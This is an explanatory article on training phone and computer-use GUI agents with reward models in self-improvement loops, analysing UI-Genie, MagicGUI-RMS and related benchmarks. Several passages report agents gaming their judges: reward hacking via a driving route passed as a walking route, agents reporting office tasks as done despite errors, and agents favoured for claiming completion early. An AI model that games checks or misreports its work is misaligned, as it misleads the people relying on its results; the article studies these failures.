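# Iterative self-improvement of GUI agents through reward-guided exploration

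## GUI agents, reward models and the self-improvement loop

A GUI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by operating a graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, icons and buttons through which people use phones and computers. It receives screenshots and outputs taps, clicks, scrolls and typed text. Because it works through the screen, it can use software that has no programming interface. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, that only such agents can reach old business systems in finance and healthcare and a great many closed-source applications.

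Since 2024, several research groups have trained GUI agents in a self-improvement loop. The agent attempts tasks in live software, a judge decides which attempts were good, and the results are used to train the agent's next version. The judge may be a program, a general-purpose model prompted to judge, or a reward model, which is a neural network trained for judging. Some groups also retrain the reward model on data from the same attempts. The loop takes much less human labour than collecting demonstrations. But when the agent and judge learn from the same attempts, scores can rise because both have improved or only because they have come to agree with each other.

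### One phone task

A GUI agent might be asked to copy the top headline from a news app into a notes app. It starts with the instruction and a screenshot of the phone's home screen. Its underlying model produces text, usually some reasoning and then a command, such as a tap at the coordinates of the news icon. A small program extracts the command, the phone executes it, and the agent receives a new screenshot. The agent reads the headline, returns to the home screen, opens the notes app, starts a note, types the headline and reports that it has finished. The full record of the attempt's screens, reasoning and actions, in order, is called a trajectory.

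The last screenshot shows a note with a line of text in it, which is weak evidence of success. The news app is no longer on the screen, so the screenshot can't confirm that the text matches the headline. The notes app may not have saved the note, or the note may be an old one. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (Beechey, Yuen and colleagues, 2026), an open-source system for training phone agents, usually just returns the phone to its home screen between attempts, because a complete reset takes several minutes. Files and clipboard contents can therefore carry over, and an agent that merely opened the notes app could end on a screen that looks the same as if it had completed the task.

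Researchers describe this situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions under incomplete information. At step t the software has a true state sₜ, which includes files, databases and network connections. The agent receives only an observation oₜ, here the screenshot, and chooses its action aₜ from the history so far:

π(aₜ | o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ)

The symbol π stands for the policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions. A judge that works from screenshots misses the same things the agent misses. A program that reads the notes app's database avoids many of these errors, but someone has to write one for each task.

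### Recorded demonstrations and live software

The older way to train a GUI agent is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given examples. The examples are recordings of people doing tasks, and the model learns to reproduce the person's action on each screen. This gives the agent a competent start but is not enough on its own.

One reason is that a recording captures a single version of an interface, while apps change with every update and redesign. Another is that errors compound. Demonstrations mostly contain screens that a competent person reaches, so an agent that opens the wrong menu lands on a screen for which it has few or no examples and is more likely to go wrong again. Hu and colleagues cite a 2011 result by Ross and colleagues showing that if an imitator errs at a rate ε per step, the expected number of mistakes over H steps grows in proportion to Hε, but the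 worst-case loss in performance can grow in proportion to H²ε. Doubling the length of a task can then quadruple that loss. Imitation also gives the agent little incentive to find a shorter route than the one its demonstrators took.

Recorded screens show only what followed the human's actions. If the agent taps the search box where the human tapped the headline, the recording has no next screen, so an evaluator can only mark the tap as different, even if searching would have led to the same article. In a dynamic environment, meaning live software in which each action changes the next screen, the agent sees the results of its own actions and can learn to recover from bad ones.

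Live software environments vary in realism. Many groups use emulators, programs that imitate a phone on a server and can restart from a known state. The phone maker vivo trains on physical phones, and vivo AI Lab's *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) lists conditions that sandboxes fail to reproduce: CAPTCHAs, pop-up advertisements, account states, unstable networks and the many versions of the same app in circulation. But real devices are slow, hard to reset and hard to check, and some actions have effects outside the phone. Beechey and colleagues point out that a local reset cannot remove a post from a social network.

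### Judging an attempt

An outcome reward gives a whole attempt 1 if it completed the task and 0 if it did not. It measures what people care about, but it carries little information. Hu and colleagues put typical trajectories at 50 to 200 steps, with a single number at the end. A failed attempt at the headline task may contain nine sensible actions and one mistyped word, and a score of 0 does not show which action caused the failure. A step reward scores one action by whether it helped. This locates the mistake, but the judgement is harder because the judge must often rate an action before its consequences are visible.

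The agent's own report is a poor substitute for either. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), the top models scored 98% on 52 tasks in web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. They lost points mostly by misreading the screen, and usually reported the work as done anyway.

Precision and recall describe how well a judge of outcomes performs. Precision is the share of passed attempts that succeeded, and recall is the share of successful attempts that the judge passed. Suppose an agent succeeds in 300 of 1,000 attempts, and the judge passes 280 attempts, 240 of which succeeded. The judge's precision is 240/280, or about 86%, and its recall is 240/300, or 80%. The 40 failed attempts that it passed are false positives.

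A judge's precision depends on the agent as well as on the judge. If this judge still passes 80% of successes and 40 in every 700 failures, but the agent succeeds in only 50 of 1,000 attempts, the judge passes 40 successes and about 54 failures, and its precision falls to 43%. With an agent that succeeds 600 times, precision rises to about 95%. Precision can therefore rise from round to round as the agent improves, even if the judge doesn't change, so a fair comparison of two judges needs the same set of attempts for both.

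### Turning scores into training

The simplest way to use the scores is supervised fine-tuning on only the attempts that the judge passed. This trains the agent to imitate its own successes, but in the example above it would also imitate 40 failures, because the method treats every attempt that passed as correct.

Reinforcement learning can use the failures as well. It adjusts the model so that actions with high rewards become more likely and actions with low rewards less so. A common version for GUI agents is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The agent makes G attempts at the same task and receives rewards r₁ to r_G. Each attempt then gets an advantage, a measure of how much better it did than its group:

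Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ their standard deviation. Suppose that the agent tries the headline task four times and succeeds once, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.433. The successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failed attempt has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. Training raises the probability of what the model wrote in the successful attempt and lowers the probability of what it wrote in the others. To keep any single update small, GRPO maximises a clipped quantity for each token (a word or fragment of a word) that the model produced:

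min( ρ·Aᵢ , clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c)·Aᵢ )

The ratio ρ is the token's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the version that made the attempt. Once ρ passes the limit c in the direction given by the sign of the advantage, the token stops contributing to the gradient.

If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. (The standard deviation is then zero too, so programmers add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) For an agent that succeeds with probability p, a group of four contains both outcomes with probability 1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴. This is 87.5% at p = 0.5 but under 19% at p = 0.05 or p = 0.95, so most of the computing time spent on very hard or very easy tasks yields no signal. False positives are particularly harmful here, because if all four attempts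 fail and the judge wrongly passes one, that attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 instead of zero.

GRPO also gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, whether it belongs to a good tap or a bad one. Beechey and colleagues regard this as "inevitably detrimental" in tasks with many steps. They use an older method, proximal policy optimization, which trains a second network to estimate how well the attempt is going at each point, so it can credit actions separately. The second network adds estimation errors of its own, and GRPO does not need one.

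### The loop and its moving parts

Put together, one round of a self-improvement loop runs as follows.

1. The system selects tasks from its current supply.
2. The agent attempts each task in live software, often several times, and the system stores the trajectories.
3. The judge scores whole attempts, single actions or both.
4. Training turns the scores into a new version of the agent, by fine-tuning on the attempts that passed, by GRPO or by some related method.
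5. In some systems the trajectories also train a new version of the judge, or guide the writing of new tasks.
6. Researchers test the new agent, ideally on tasks and with a judge that played no part in its training, and the next round begins.

The agent, the judge and the task supply can each change between rounds. The agent always does. There is good reason to change the task supply too, because GRPO gets no training signal from tasks the agent has mastered. The way the task supply changes as the agent improves is the curriculum. Beechey and colleagues go further and propose moving task selection and verification out of the environment and into the agent, with learned components gradually replacing curated task sets and external judges.

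Retraining the reward model can help because a stronger agent produces attempts unlike those in the reward model's training data. The risk depends on the source of the new labels. Checking the software's actual state adds outside information, but labels derived from the reward model's earlier scores can repeat its mistakes. The agent also trains on those scores, so it learns to produce more of what the reward model already accepts. UI-Genie faces this problem because it retrains both models on their own explorations.

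Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the judge's score without doing the task. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the checking program looks only at the waypoints, an agent could earn credit for a driving route. Drift occurs when the agent, the judge or the task supply gradually moves away from what people wanted, with no single exploit behind the change. For example, an agent might slowly come to write shorter and vaguer notes because a judge keeps passing them.

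### A precursor from 2022

DeepMind had already alternated between updating a judge and retraining an agent, though in a simulated 3D house and not on a phone. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, first trained agents to imitate people who followed each other's instructions in the house. Human raters then watched recordings and marked moments of progress or regress, about 5.1 million marks over 364,690 episodes. From these marks the team trained a reward model that assigned a utility U to everything that had happened up to a given moment. Between two moments of the same episode, the modelled probability that a rater prefers the later one was

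1 / (1 + exp(−(U_later − U_earlier)))

The agent's reward at each step was the change in utility, U(xₜ₊₁) − U(xₜ), where xₜ is the episode up to step t. This step reward was learned from people.

The team then ran the full cycle twice on one kind of task, building a tower. It collected 55,000 episodes with the imitation agent, had people annotate them, trained a reward model on the annotations and used that model to train a new agent. It then collected and annotated another 66,000 episodes with the new agent, updated the reward model on both sets and trained a second agent. Each round produced a better agent, and the second scored above humans on a test for that task. People judged the test, so the gain cannot just be the agent learning to agree with its reward model. However, the result covers only one kind of task and two rounds.

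The team also explained that the reward model needed fresh data because raters judge only the behaviour they see. The model was therefore useful only "in the neighbourhood of the current policy", and further training moved the agent outside it. Agents trained with programmed rewards, using hand-written checks on six scripted tasks, did well on those tasks but poorly when people gave the instructions. Later GUI loops mostly still alternate between collecting judgements and training the agent, but they replace the human raters with models or programs. This makes each round far cheaper, but it removes the independent human judgement that made DeepMind's result easy to trust.

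### The benchmarks

AndroidWorld, AndroidLab and WebArena recur as benchmarks in work on GUI agents. AndroidWorld sets tasks in apps on an emulated Android phone. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* gives a score of 84.9 on it, the best among open-source models, and *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes it as near saturation for specialized agents on simpler, single-app tasks. AndroidLab also tests agents in Android apps on virtual devices. WebArena uses working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a code-management site, which researchers host themselves so that every agent is tested on the same pages.

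OSWorld tests agents on 369 tasks in real desktop operating systems. As of August 2026, the best system on OSWorld-Verified, its revised version, scored 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, working from the screen alone, scored 86.0%.

These tasks take a person a median of about two minutes. OSWorld 2.0 replaces them with 108 workflows that take a median of 1.6 hours, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records while new messages arrive. At its release in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the workflows and scored 54.8% with partial credit. Newer models score much higher. Steel.dev's tracker lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% for full completion and 77.9% with partial credit, but these figures are not directly comparable with the June ones because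 the tasks and grading were modified. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% for that model, which Steel.dev lists as a partial-credit score on an offline subset of the tasks.

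## UI-Genie: agent and reward model retrained on their own explorations

In *UI-Genie* (NeurIPS 2025), Xiao, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and vivo AI Lab retrained a phone agent and its reward model together over three rounds. The agent's success rate on AndroidLab rose from 18.1% to 38.7%, and a score for the reward model's judgements of single steps rose from 68.2% to 79.6%. Xiao and colleagues attribute each gain partly to the other, because a stronger agent produces better trajectories for training the reward model, and a better reward model guides the agent to solutions of harder tasks.

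### The reward model

The reward model, UI-Genie-RM, evaluates one candidate action at a time. Its input contains the task goal, the current screenshot, the candidate action and a history of the attempt. The history interleaves screenshots with actions for the five most recent steps. It includes only short descriptions of older steps, such as "Access Categories & Budget section", because screenshots take far more computation than text.

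Xiao and colleagues also use the headline task as an example, in which the reward model needs the earlier news screen to check the text in the note. Five screenshots barely cover this short task. Suppose the agent opens the news app, returns to the home screen, opens the notes app, starts a note, types the headline and saves it. When it reports that it has finished, the news screen is the fifth screenshot back. One extra step, such as closing a pop-up, would push that screen out of the window and leave the reward model with only a description in its place.

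The agent writes that description together with the action, before the phone has executed anything. "Save the note" therefore records what the agent intended, and it stays the same even if the tap misses the button. For the early part of a long task, the judge depends on the agent's own descriptions.

The agent can open an app, tap, long-press, swipe, type, press a system button, wait or end the attempt. Because ending the attempt is itself an action, one reward model can give both step rewards and outcome rewards. Ending with the status "success" is correct only if the task is complete, so the reward for that action also serves as the outcome reward for the whole attempt.

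UI-Genie-RM is a version of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that processes images and text, with 7 billion parameters. Xiao and colleagues added two special tokens to its vocabulary, y⁺ for a correct action and y⁻ for an incorrect one, and trained it to produce the right token after reading the input. The training minimises

L = − Σ log P(y⁺ | G, Iₜ, H, Aₜ⁺) − Σ log P(y⁻ | G, Iₜ, H, Aₜ⁻)

Here G is the goal, Iₜ is the current screenshot, H is the history, and Aₜ⁺ and Aₜ⁻ are candidate actions labeled "correct" and "incorrect". An example adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gives the right token a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gives it a probability of 0.1. The search described below needs a graded score rather than a binary label. The paper does not define one, but the probability of y⁺ is the obvious choice.

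### The first 458,000 labels

Before any exploration, Xiao and colleagues built about 458,000 labelled examples from three sets of human demonstrations on Android phones: AndroidControl, AMEX and the training recordings of AndroidLab. Together these sets contain almost 19,000 trajectories and 128,000 steps. The demonstrations contain mostly correct actions, so the main difficulty was getting realistic wrong ones.

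To label single steps as correct or incorrect, the researchers fine-tuned an initial agent on the recordings, sampled its predictions on recorded screens and compared them with the human's actions. A prediction counted as correct if it had the same action type, any tap landed inside the right element, and any typed text meant the same as the human's. This rule takes little effort to apply, but like any comparison with recorded screens, it labels valid alternative routes "incorrect".

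For whole attempts, the researchers damaged successful recordings by cutting some off early, replacing parts of others with actions from a different task in the same app, and adding needless steps after the task was complete. On the headline task, this could produce an attempt that stops at the empty note, one that switches to deleting an old note, or one that keeps tapping after the save. None of these methods is designed to produce an attempt that is correct except for one mistyped word.

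The last source was hard negatives, wrong examples that a model is likely to accept. AMEX includes descriptions of what the elements on each screen do. An open language model turned these into descriptions of possible actions, which a preliminary reward model then evaluated. Xiao and colleagues kept the wrong actions that the reward model had accepted.

Exploration later added 59,000 examples, for a total of 517,000. Nearly nine tenths of the total derive from recordings that people made. The paper marks this dataset as free of manual annotation, which is true only of the labels that the programs and models generated.

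### One exploration

The simplest way to explore, letting the agent attempt each task many times and keeping the successes, would yield very few successes on long tasks if the agent rarely completes them. Xiao and colleagues also rejected Monte Carlo tree search, which plays many attempts to the end and uses the results to decide which early moves to explore further. They found that it required too much computation and was poorly suited to interfaces where many actions, such as tapping a blank area, change nothing.

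UI-Genie uses a reward-guided beam search, which follows several partial attempts in parallel and drops the weakest at each step. The agent first proposes ten candidate actions, and the reward model, UI-Genie-RM, scores them. The system then ranks the resulting paths by cumulative reward, the total of the scores along each path so far, and keeps the best five. If the agent proposes ten actions for each of the five paths, the reward model has 50 candidates to score per step.

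On the headline task, most of the first ten candidates would probably open the news app, while one or two might open the notes app. Suppose that opening the news app scores 0.9 and opening the notes app scores 0.6. A path that opens the notes app and then takes a step that scores 0.9 totals 1.5. It ranks behind a path with scores of 0.9 and 0.8, which totals 1.7, and may be dropped, although a person could do the task in that order too. The five surviving paths may also be nearly identical, since the ten candidates come from one agent and often repeat each other.

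When an attempt ends, UI-Genie-RM judges whether it succeeded. Attempts that pass go into the agent's training set, and supervised fine-tuning on them produces the next agent. The three rounds yielded the dataset UI-Genie-Agent-16k. According to the paper's own table, the dataset contains 16,000 steps in 2,208 trajectories, about seven steps each, so the paper is wrong to describe it as "16k high-quality trajectories".

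UI-Genie-RM's step scores determine which paths survive the search, and the same network then evaluates whether each surviving path ended correctly, using much the same history. The outcome verdict is therefore not independent of the step scores, but the two can differ. Xiao and colleagues show an attempt that received favourable guidance at every step and still failed the final check.

### Labelling steps by continuation

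Training the next reward model also requires step labels from the explorations. If an attempt passed, every step in it is labeled correct. A failed attempt may contain many good steps before the one that caused the failure, so the system returns to each intermediate step and lets the agent continue from there five times. If at least one continuation completes the task, the step is labeled correct.

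The idea comes from work on mathematics, where *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labelled a step in a solution by having a language model finish the solution several times and checking whether any attempt reached the known answer. Phone tasks have no such answer key. UI-Genie's pipeline evaluates outcomes only with its reward model, UI-Genie-RM, so the label depends on both the agent and the reward model, and both make mistakes.

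The agent can miss a good step if all five continuations from it fail. This happens with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, when each continuation has a 20% chance of completing the task, and 77% when each has a 5% chance. The third round deliberately used long and hard tasks, where such low chances are common.

The judge can pass a bad step because the rule requires only one of the five attempts to be judged successful. Suppose a step makes the task impossible, for instance by deleting the file the task is about, and the judge wrongly passes 10% of failed attempts. The chance that it passes at least one of the five is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, about four times the error rate for a single attempt.

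Both errors fit into one formula. Let p be the chance that a continuation truly succeeds, r the judge's recall and f the share of failed attempts that it passes. One continuation then passes with probability

q = p·r + (1 − p)·f

and the step gets the label "correct" with probability 1 − (1 − q)⁵. With p = 0.2, r = 0.8 and f = 0.1, a viable step gets that label 75% of the time, against 41% for a hopeless one. More continuations do not solve the problem. With ten, a perfect judge would miss the viable step only 11% of the time, but a judge with f = 0.1 would pass the hopeless one 65% of the time.

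The calculation optimistically assumes that the judge's errors are independent. If the agent keeps ending on the same misleading screen, the judge will tend to pass either all five continuations or none. Fewer hopeless steps may then pass overall, but the errors concentrate in particular tasks, where the next reward model can learn them as a pattern.

Even a perfect judge would leave another problem. The rule tests whether the task is still possible after a step, and in a phone interface it usually is. A tap on a blank area leaves the screen unchanged. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time from that screen, there is a 99% chance that at least one of five continuations succeeds, and the useless tap gets the label "correct". The same happens when the agent opens the wrong menu and can press the back button. As the agent gets better at recovering, more of its useless steps get this label. DeepMind's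 reward model for its simulated house avoided this by rewarding the change in utility, so an action that achieved nothing received a reward of about zero.

Such steps are common errors. In *AndroidFlux*, a study of how phone agents recover from errors, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) had people find the first error in each of 80 failed attempts. In 18 of them, the agent was repeating an action that had already failed or going back and forth without progress.

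To continue from the middle of an attempt, the system must also return the phone to the state it was in at that point. The paper does not explain how the system does this. The usual method is to replay the earlier actions, but Lim and colleagues could not reproduce the intended state that way in 15 of their 80 cases, and loaded saved copies of the emulator instead.

### How such labels fared in mathematics

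Nobody has published a comparison of UI-Genie's exploration labels with human labels. Several groups have made this comparison for the same labelling rule in mathematics, where the final answer can be checked. Wang and colleagues annotated 160 steps by hand and found that the labels were correct for 86% of them when the model continued each step four times. Accuracy fell with more continuations, which they attributed to false positives.

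Later results on harder material were worse. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the rule agreed with human step labels only 61% to 67% of the time across seven models. One cause was that wrong steps passed when the model later corrected the mistake. When they used another language model to find and discount continuations with such corrections, agreement rose to between 67% and 71%.

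*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite error when the model was weak, with continuation labels marking good steps as wrong mostly on problems the model seldom solved. With a stronger model, which could repair more mistakes, the labels marked bad steps as correct mostly on problems it usually solved. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared reward models trained on different kinds of labels. On a test of finding errors, those trained on continuation labels did worst, despite having the most data. Those trained on another model's step-by-step judgements did better, and those trained on human labels did best with the least data.

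These results suggest that noise of this kind is normal even with a reliable check on the outcome, and UI-Genie's check is less reliable. Continuation labels can still be useful. Wang and colleagues trained a model with them and raised its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 77.9% to 84.1%.

### Three rounds of tasks

Xiao and colleagues made the tasks harder over three rounds. In the first, the agent explored using instructions taken directly from the AndroidLab and AMEX training data. For the second, a language model wrote new tasks based on descriptions of the apps and examples of earlier tasks. The third combined a filtered set of previously failed tasks with complex scenarios of more than ten steps, which the researchers wrote by hand. The system obtained the new trajectories "without manual annotation", but people wrote some of the tasks and recorded the demonstrations that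 both models started from.

Retrying failed tasks is sensible because the search may now succeed, but it also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly passes 10% of attempts at an impossible task, that task has a 19% chance of passing at least once in two tries. When it passes, a false solution enters the training set.

### What the agent gained

AndroidLab uses its own rules, not UI-Genie-RM, to check whether an attempt has met all the sub-goals of a task, so the agent's gain on the benchmark can't come merely from learning to score well with its reward model. With 138 tasks, the standard error of a score near 39% is about four percentage points, and the rise of 20.6 points is roughly four times the standard error of the difference. The lead of 2.5 points over AutoGLM, the best earlier system in the comparison, is too small to show that the agent is better.

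The new trajectories also improved models not used in the search. Xiao and colleagues trained models with 3 billion and 72 billion parameters on the finished dataset together with the human demonstrations. The 72-billion model scored 41.2%, compared with 25.0% for a conventionally fine-tuned model of the same size. The 3-billion model scored 28.8%, which also beat the conventionally fine-tuned 72-billion model. This is good evidence that most of the trajectories contain usable solutions, and it is an impressive result for a dataset one eighth the size of the set of human demonstrations.

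The gain is less certain beyond AndroidLab, whose training data supplied some of the first-round instructions, so the agent practised on tasks related to the test. Android Agent Arena, a set of 201 tasks in popular online apps, is less closely related to the agent's training tasks. The 7-billion-parameter agent completed 20.4% of them according to the benchmark's checking functions, while UI-TARS, an earlier GUI agent of the same size, completed 16.9%. Each figure has a standard error of nearly three points. UI-TARS did better on tasks of medium difficulty, completing 9.1% compared with 6.5%, and neither agent completed any of the hard tasks.

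### What the reward model gained

Xiao and colleagues built a benchmark to test UI-Genie-RM because none existed for reward models of GUI agents. UI-Genie-RM's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 79.6 on single steps and 82.1 on outcomes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best general-purpose model they prompted to judge, scored 72.9 and 74.3.

All the judges scored lower on longer tasks. UI-Genie-RM scored 83.5 for steps and 84.3 for outcomes on tasks of fewer than five steps, but 68.7 and 70.5 on tasks of more than ten steps. The agent most needs guidance on the longest tasks, and human demonstrations of them are the hardest to collect.

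Xiao and colleagues then varied the history and trained separate models for steps and outcomes:

| Earlier screenshots | Model | Steps, all tasks | Steps, hard tasks | Outcomes, all tasks | Outcomes, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no text history | Joint | 61.3 | 50.8 | 60.5 | 48.2 |
| 1 | Joint | 72.4 | 64.7 | 73.8 | 66.1 |
| 3 | Joint | 77.8 | 71.5 | 79.5 | 72.3 |
| 5 | Separate | 75.2 | 70.3 | 73.4 | 62.1 |
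| 5 | Joint | 79.6 | 68.7 | 82.1 | 70.5 |

History clearly matters, because the judge loses about 20 points without it. Treating "task complete" as one more action also seems to help, especially for outcomes, where the joint model scores 8.7 points higher than the separate one. On hard tasks, three screenshots score higher than five on both measures, so the results only partly support the paper's claim that longer histories help particularly on these tasks. The differences are small and the number of hard examples is unknown, so this may be chance, but nothing in the table suggests that a longer window would help more.

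Xiao and colleagues also ran a more practical best-of-10 test, in which an agent proposes ten actions for each screen and the reward model chooses one. They used recorded screens from AndroidControl and unmodified Qwen2.5-VL models. For the smallest model, the share of steps that matched the human's rose from 60.3% to 63.1%, and the share of tasks with every step matching rose from 7.5% to 10.2%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the step score barely rose, from 64.9% to 65.2%, and the task score rose from 14.7% to 16.2%. Its step score on hard tasks fell from 61.1% to 58.9%.

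These gains are modest for a reward model with an F1 near 80. Testing on recorded screens understates the benefit, since a valid alternative to the human's action counts as wrong, and the ten proposals may often be the same. The benchmark that produced the F1 score is also easier than choosing actions during a search. In the benchmark, the reward model has to tell the recorded action from one that a program has found to be wrong, whereas in a search it has to find the best of several plausible actions.

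### Whether the two models improved each other

Between the first round and the last, the agent, the reward model, the training data and the tasks all changed. Showing that the two models improved each other would require holding one of them fixed. For example, the original reward model could guide and judge all three rounds, with the same tasks and the same amount of exploration. If the resulting agent also reached about 38% on AndroidLab, then retraining the reward model would have improved the agent little. The reverse experiment would retrain the reward model each round on attempts from the original agent. The paper includes neither experiment. Its ablations cover the reward model's history and joint training, and its appendix gives training settings, prompts and example trajectories.

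The timing of the gains also counts against part of the claim of mutual improvement. Xiao and colleagues report that the largest gain came in the first round, before either the agent or the reward model had been retrained, so mutual improvement cannot explain it. That gain shows that a reward model trained mainly on human demonstrations was good enough to find useful trajectories. The later, smaller gains may have depended on the retrained reward model, but they could equally have come from new tasks and further practice.

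The reward model can learn something new from its own verdicts on single steps, but not from its verdicts on whether an attempt completed the task. UI-Genie-RM first scores a tap before the result is available. Its later scores for continuations draw on the screens that followed, which come from live software rather than the model, and the labels apply this new evidence to the earlier step. No such evidence arrives after the verdict on completion. If UI-Genie-RM wrongly accepts an attempt as complete, every step of that attempt is labeled "correct". Because the system treats completion as an action, this would include the mistaken claim to have finished, so the next version learns to accept that claim with more confidence.

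UI-Genie reports scores from before and after retraining only for the reward model's judgements of steps, the more favourable half of its task. That score rose from 68.2% to 79.6%, a large gain compared with the sampling error of a test with 600 pairs of actions. The correct actions in that test came from human recordings, so the reward model cannot have raised its score just by agreeing with itself. For outcomes, the paper reports only the final score, so it doesn't show whether retraining improved or worsened the verdicts that decide what the agent learns.

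Even the final outcome score is hard to generalise to exploration. The outcome test contains 450 successful and 450 failed attempts, but only 50 of the failures are real failures by an agent. The other 400 are human recordings that the researchers damaged with the same three methods they used for the training data, so a high score may largely reflect skill at recognising cut-off and spliced recordings. The step test has a milder form of the same problem, since its wrong actions come from the same agent and matching rule that produced training examples.

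Even if the score did carry over, the labels would be noisy. An F1 of 82.1 on equal numbers of successes and failures does not determine the error rate, but if precision and recall are equal, UI-Genie-RM accepts about 18% of failures. A step that cannot lead to success then has a 63% chance of being labeled "correct" after five continuations. The actual rate of accepted failures could be much lower if UI-Genie-RM also rejects more successes, but the paper does not report precision and recall separately.

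### An outside test of the labels

Xiao and colleagues released their data, and Lim and colleagues used it to train reward models from a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Two of these learned from pairs of actions to score the better one higher, and they ranked 90% and 92% of held-out UI-Genie pairs correctly. A third, with a two-token output like UI-Genie-RM's, ranked 88% correctly.

Lim and colleagues then tested the reward models on 100 pairs of actions from situations that phone agents had reached themselves. In 72 of the pairs, the agent had just made an error. To determine the better action in each pair, they executed each one in AndroidWorld and let twelve different agents continue from the result. A program checked whether each agent completed the task, and the action that led to more successes counted as better. The first two reward models chose the better action 49% and 52% of the time,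 and the two-token model 45%. With 100 pairs, none of these results is distinguishable from chance.

The test is noisy, because half of the pairs rest on a margin of only two agents out of twelve. Noise cannot fully explain the result, though, because three GUI agents with no training as judges ranked 58% to 60% of the same pairs correctly by choosing the action to which they assigned the higher probability. Lim and colleagues blame UI-Genie's negative examples, most of which are altered versions of correct behaviour. Few are actions that an agent took after it had already gone wrong, so they give a reward model little training in the situations where an agent most needs a judge. The result does not apply directly to UI-Genie-RM, which had a different base model and trained on the full dataset, but it shows that a high score on UI-Genie's own kind of test may be a poor predictor of performance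 elsewhere.

Lim and colleagues also trained a small agent with a form of GRPO, keeping one of these reward models fixed throughout. They had to add a rule against ending tasks early, because the reward model could otherwise favour claiming completion when the task was unfinished. UI-Genie's outcome verdict depends on that same action.

With UI-Genie's screens as the only training situations, the agent's success rate rose from 20.0% to 23.1% on tasks from a normal start and fell from 21.5% to 16.9% on tasks resumed after an error. When 60% of the situations came from around agents' errors instead, the rates were 27.7% and 26.2%. The test had only 65 tasks, and changing only the random seed had moved results by three to six points in earlier runs. Still, all five training sets that included situations from around errors gave a higher average than UI-Genie's screens alone. The judge stayed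 frozen throughout, so in this experiment changing the training situations was enough to improve the agent.

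## MagicGUI-RMS, GAIA and CoPC: other ways to train the judge with the agent

UI-Genie's new labels all depended on its own reward model's judgments. Three designs from 2026 use other sources for their labels. In MagicGUI-RMS, a larger general-purpose model corrects the trained judge. GAIA compares actions with those that people recorded, and CoPC measures the distance to a known click position.

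### MagicGUI-RMS: one judge overrules another

*MagicGUI-RMS* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), from the phone maker Honor, gives a phone agent two judges. The domain-specific reward model (DS-RM) is Qwen3-VL-8B fine-tuned on phone tasks. The general-purpose reward model is OpenAI's GPT-4o with a prompt, which stays the same throughout.

At each step, the agent proposes an action, and DS-RM accepts or rejects it with a reason. If DS-RM rejects the action, it also suggests a corrected one. GPT-4o then reviews all of this and judges whether DS-RM's verdict is correct, whether the task is finished and which of the two actions is better. The action GPT-4o selects goes into the agent's training set, and cases where it overrules DS-RM go into DS-RM's training set.

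Li and colleagues use a cinema booking to illustrate the division of work. The agent was about to tap "Confirm Seat Selection", and DS-RM accepted the tap because it suited the screen. GPT-4o detected that the screening was on a different date from the one in the instruction.

DS-RM is first fine-tuned on about 73,000 examples, most of which depend on recorded human actions. The easy wrong examples are made by swapping the instruction or splicing two tasks together, the moderate ones are actions by other agents that misunderstood the task, and the hard ones are plausible mistakes by Honor's own agent. DS-RM is then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a right verdict, −0.5 for accepting a wrong action and −0.2 for rejecting a right one. The larger penalty is meant to keep false positives out of the agent's training data, but its effect is mild. If DS-RM gives an action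 probability p of being correct, the expected reward is 1.5p − 0.5 for accepting it and 1 − 1.2p for rejecting it. Accepting has the higher expected reward once p exceeds about 56%, compared with 50% under equal penalties.

Li and colleagues ran two feedback rounds of 2,154 attempts each. The agent's step success rate rose from 74.1% to 76.6% and then to 78.6%. The starting figure equals the agent's exact-match score on Honor's recorded phone tasks, so the test apparently compares each action with a human's. The gain therefore reflects more than growing agreement with GPT-4o, but it does not show that the agent finishes more tasks. DS-RM's own success rate rose from 73.6% to 76.5% and then to 78.3%, but the paper does not define success rate for a judge. Li and colleagues did not test training the agent with DS-RM held fixed.

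GPT-4o is an odd choice of teacher, because it judges recorded actions much less accurately than DS-RM does:

| Judge | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before fine-tuning | 74.3 | 58.1 | 29.5 |
| GPT-4o alone | 87.6 | 54.6 | 33.5 |
| DS-RM alone | 93.1 | 97.3 | 66.7 |
| DS-RM with GPT-4o | 93.6 | 96.1 | 68.0 |

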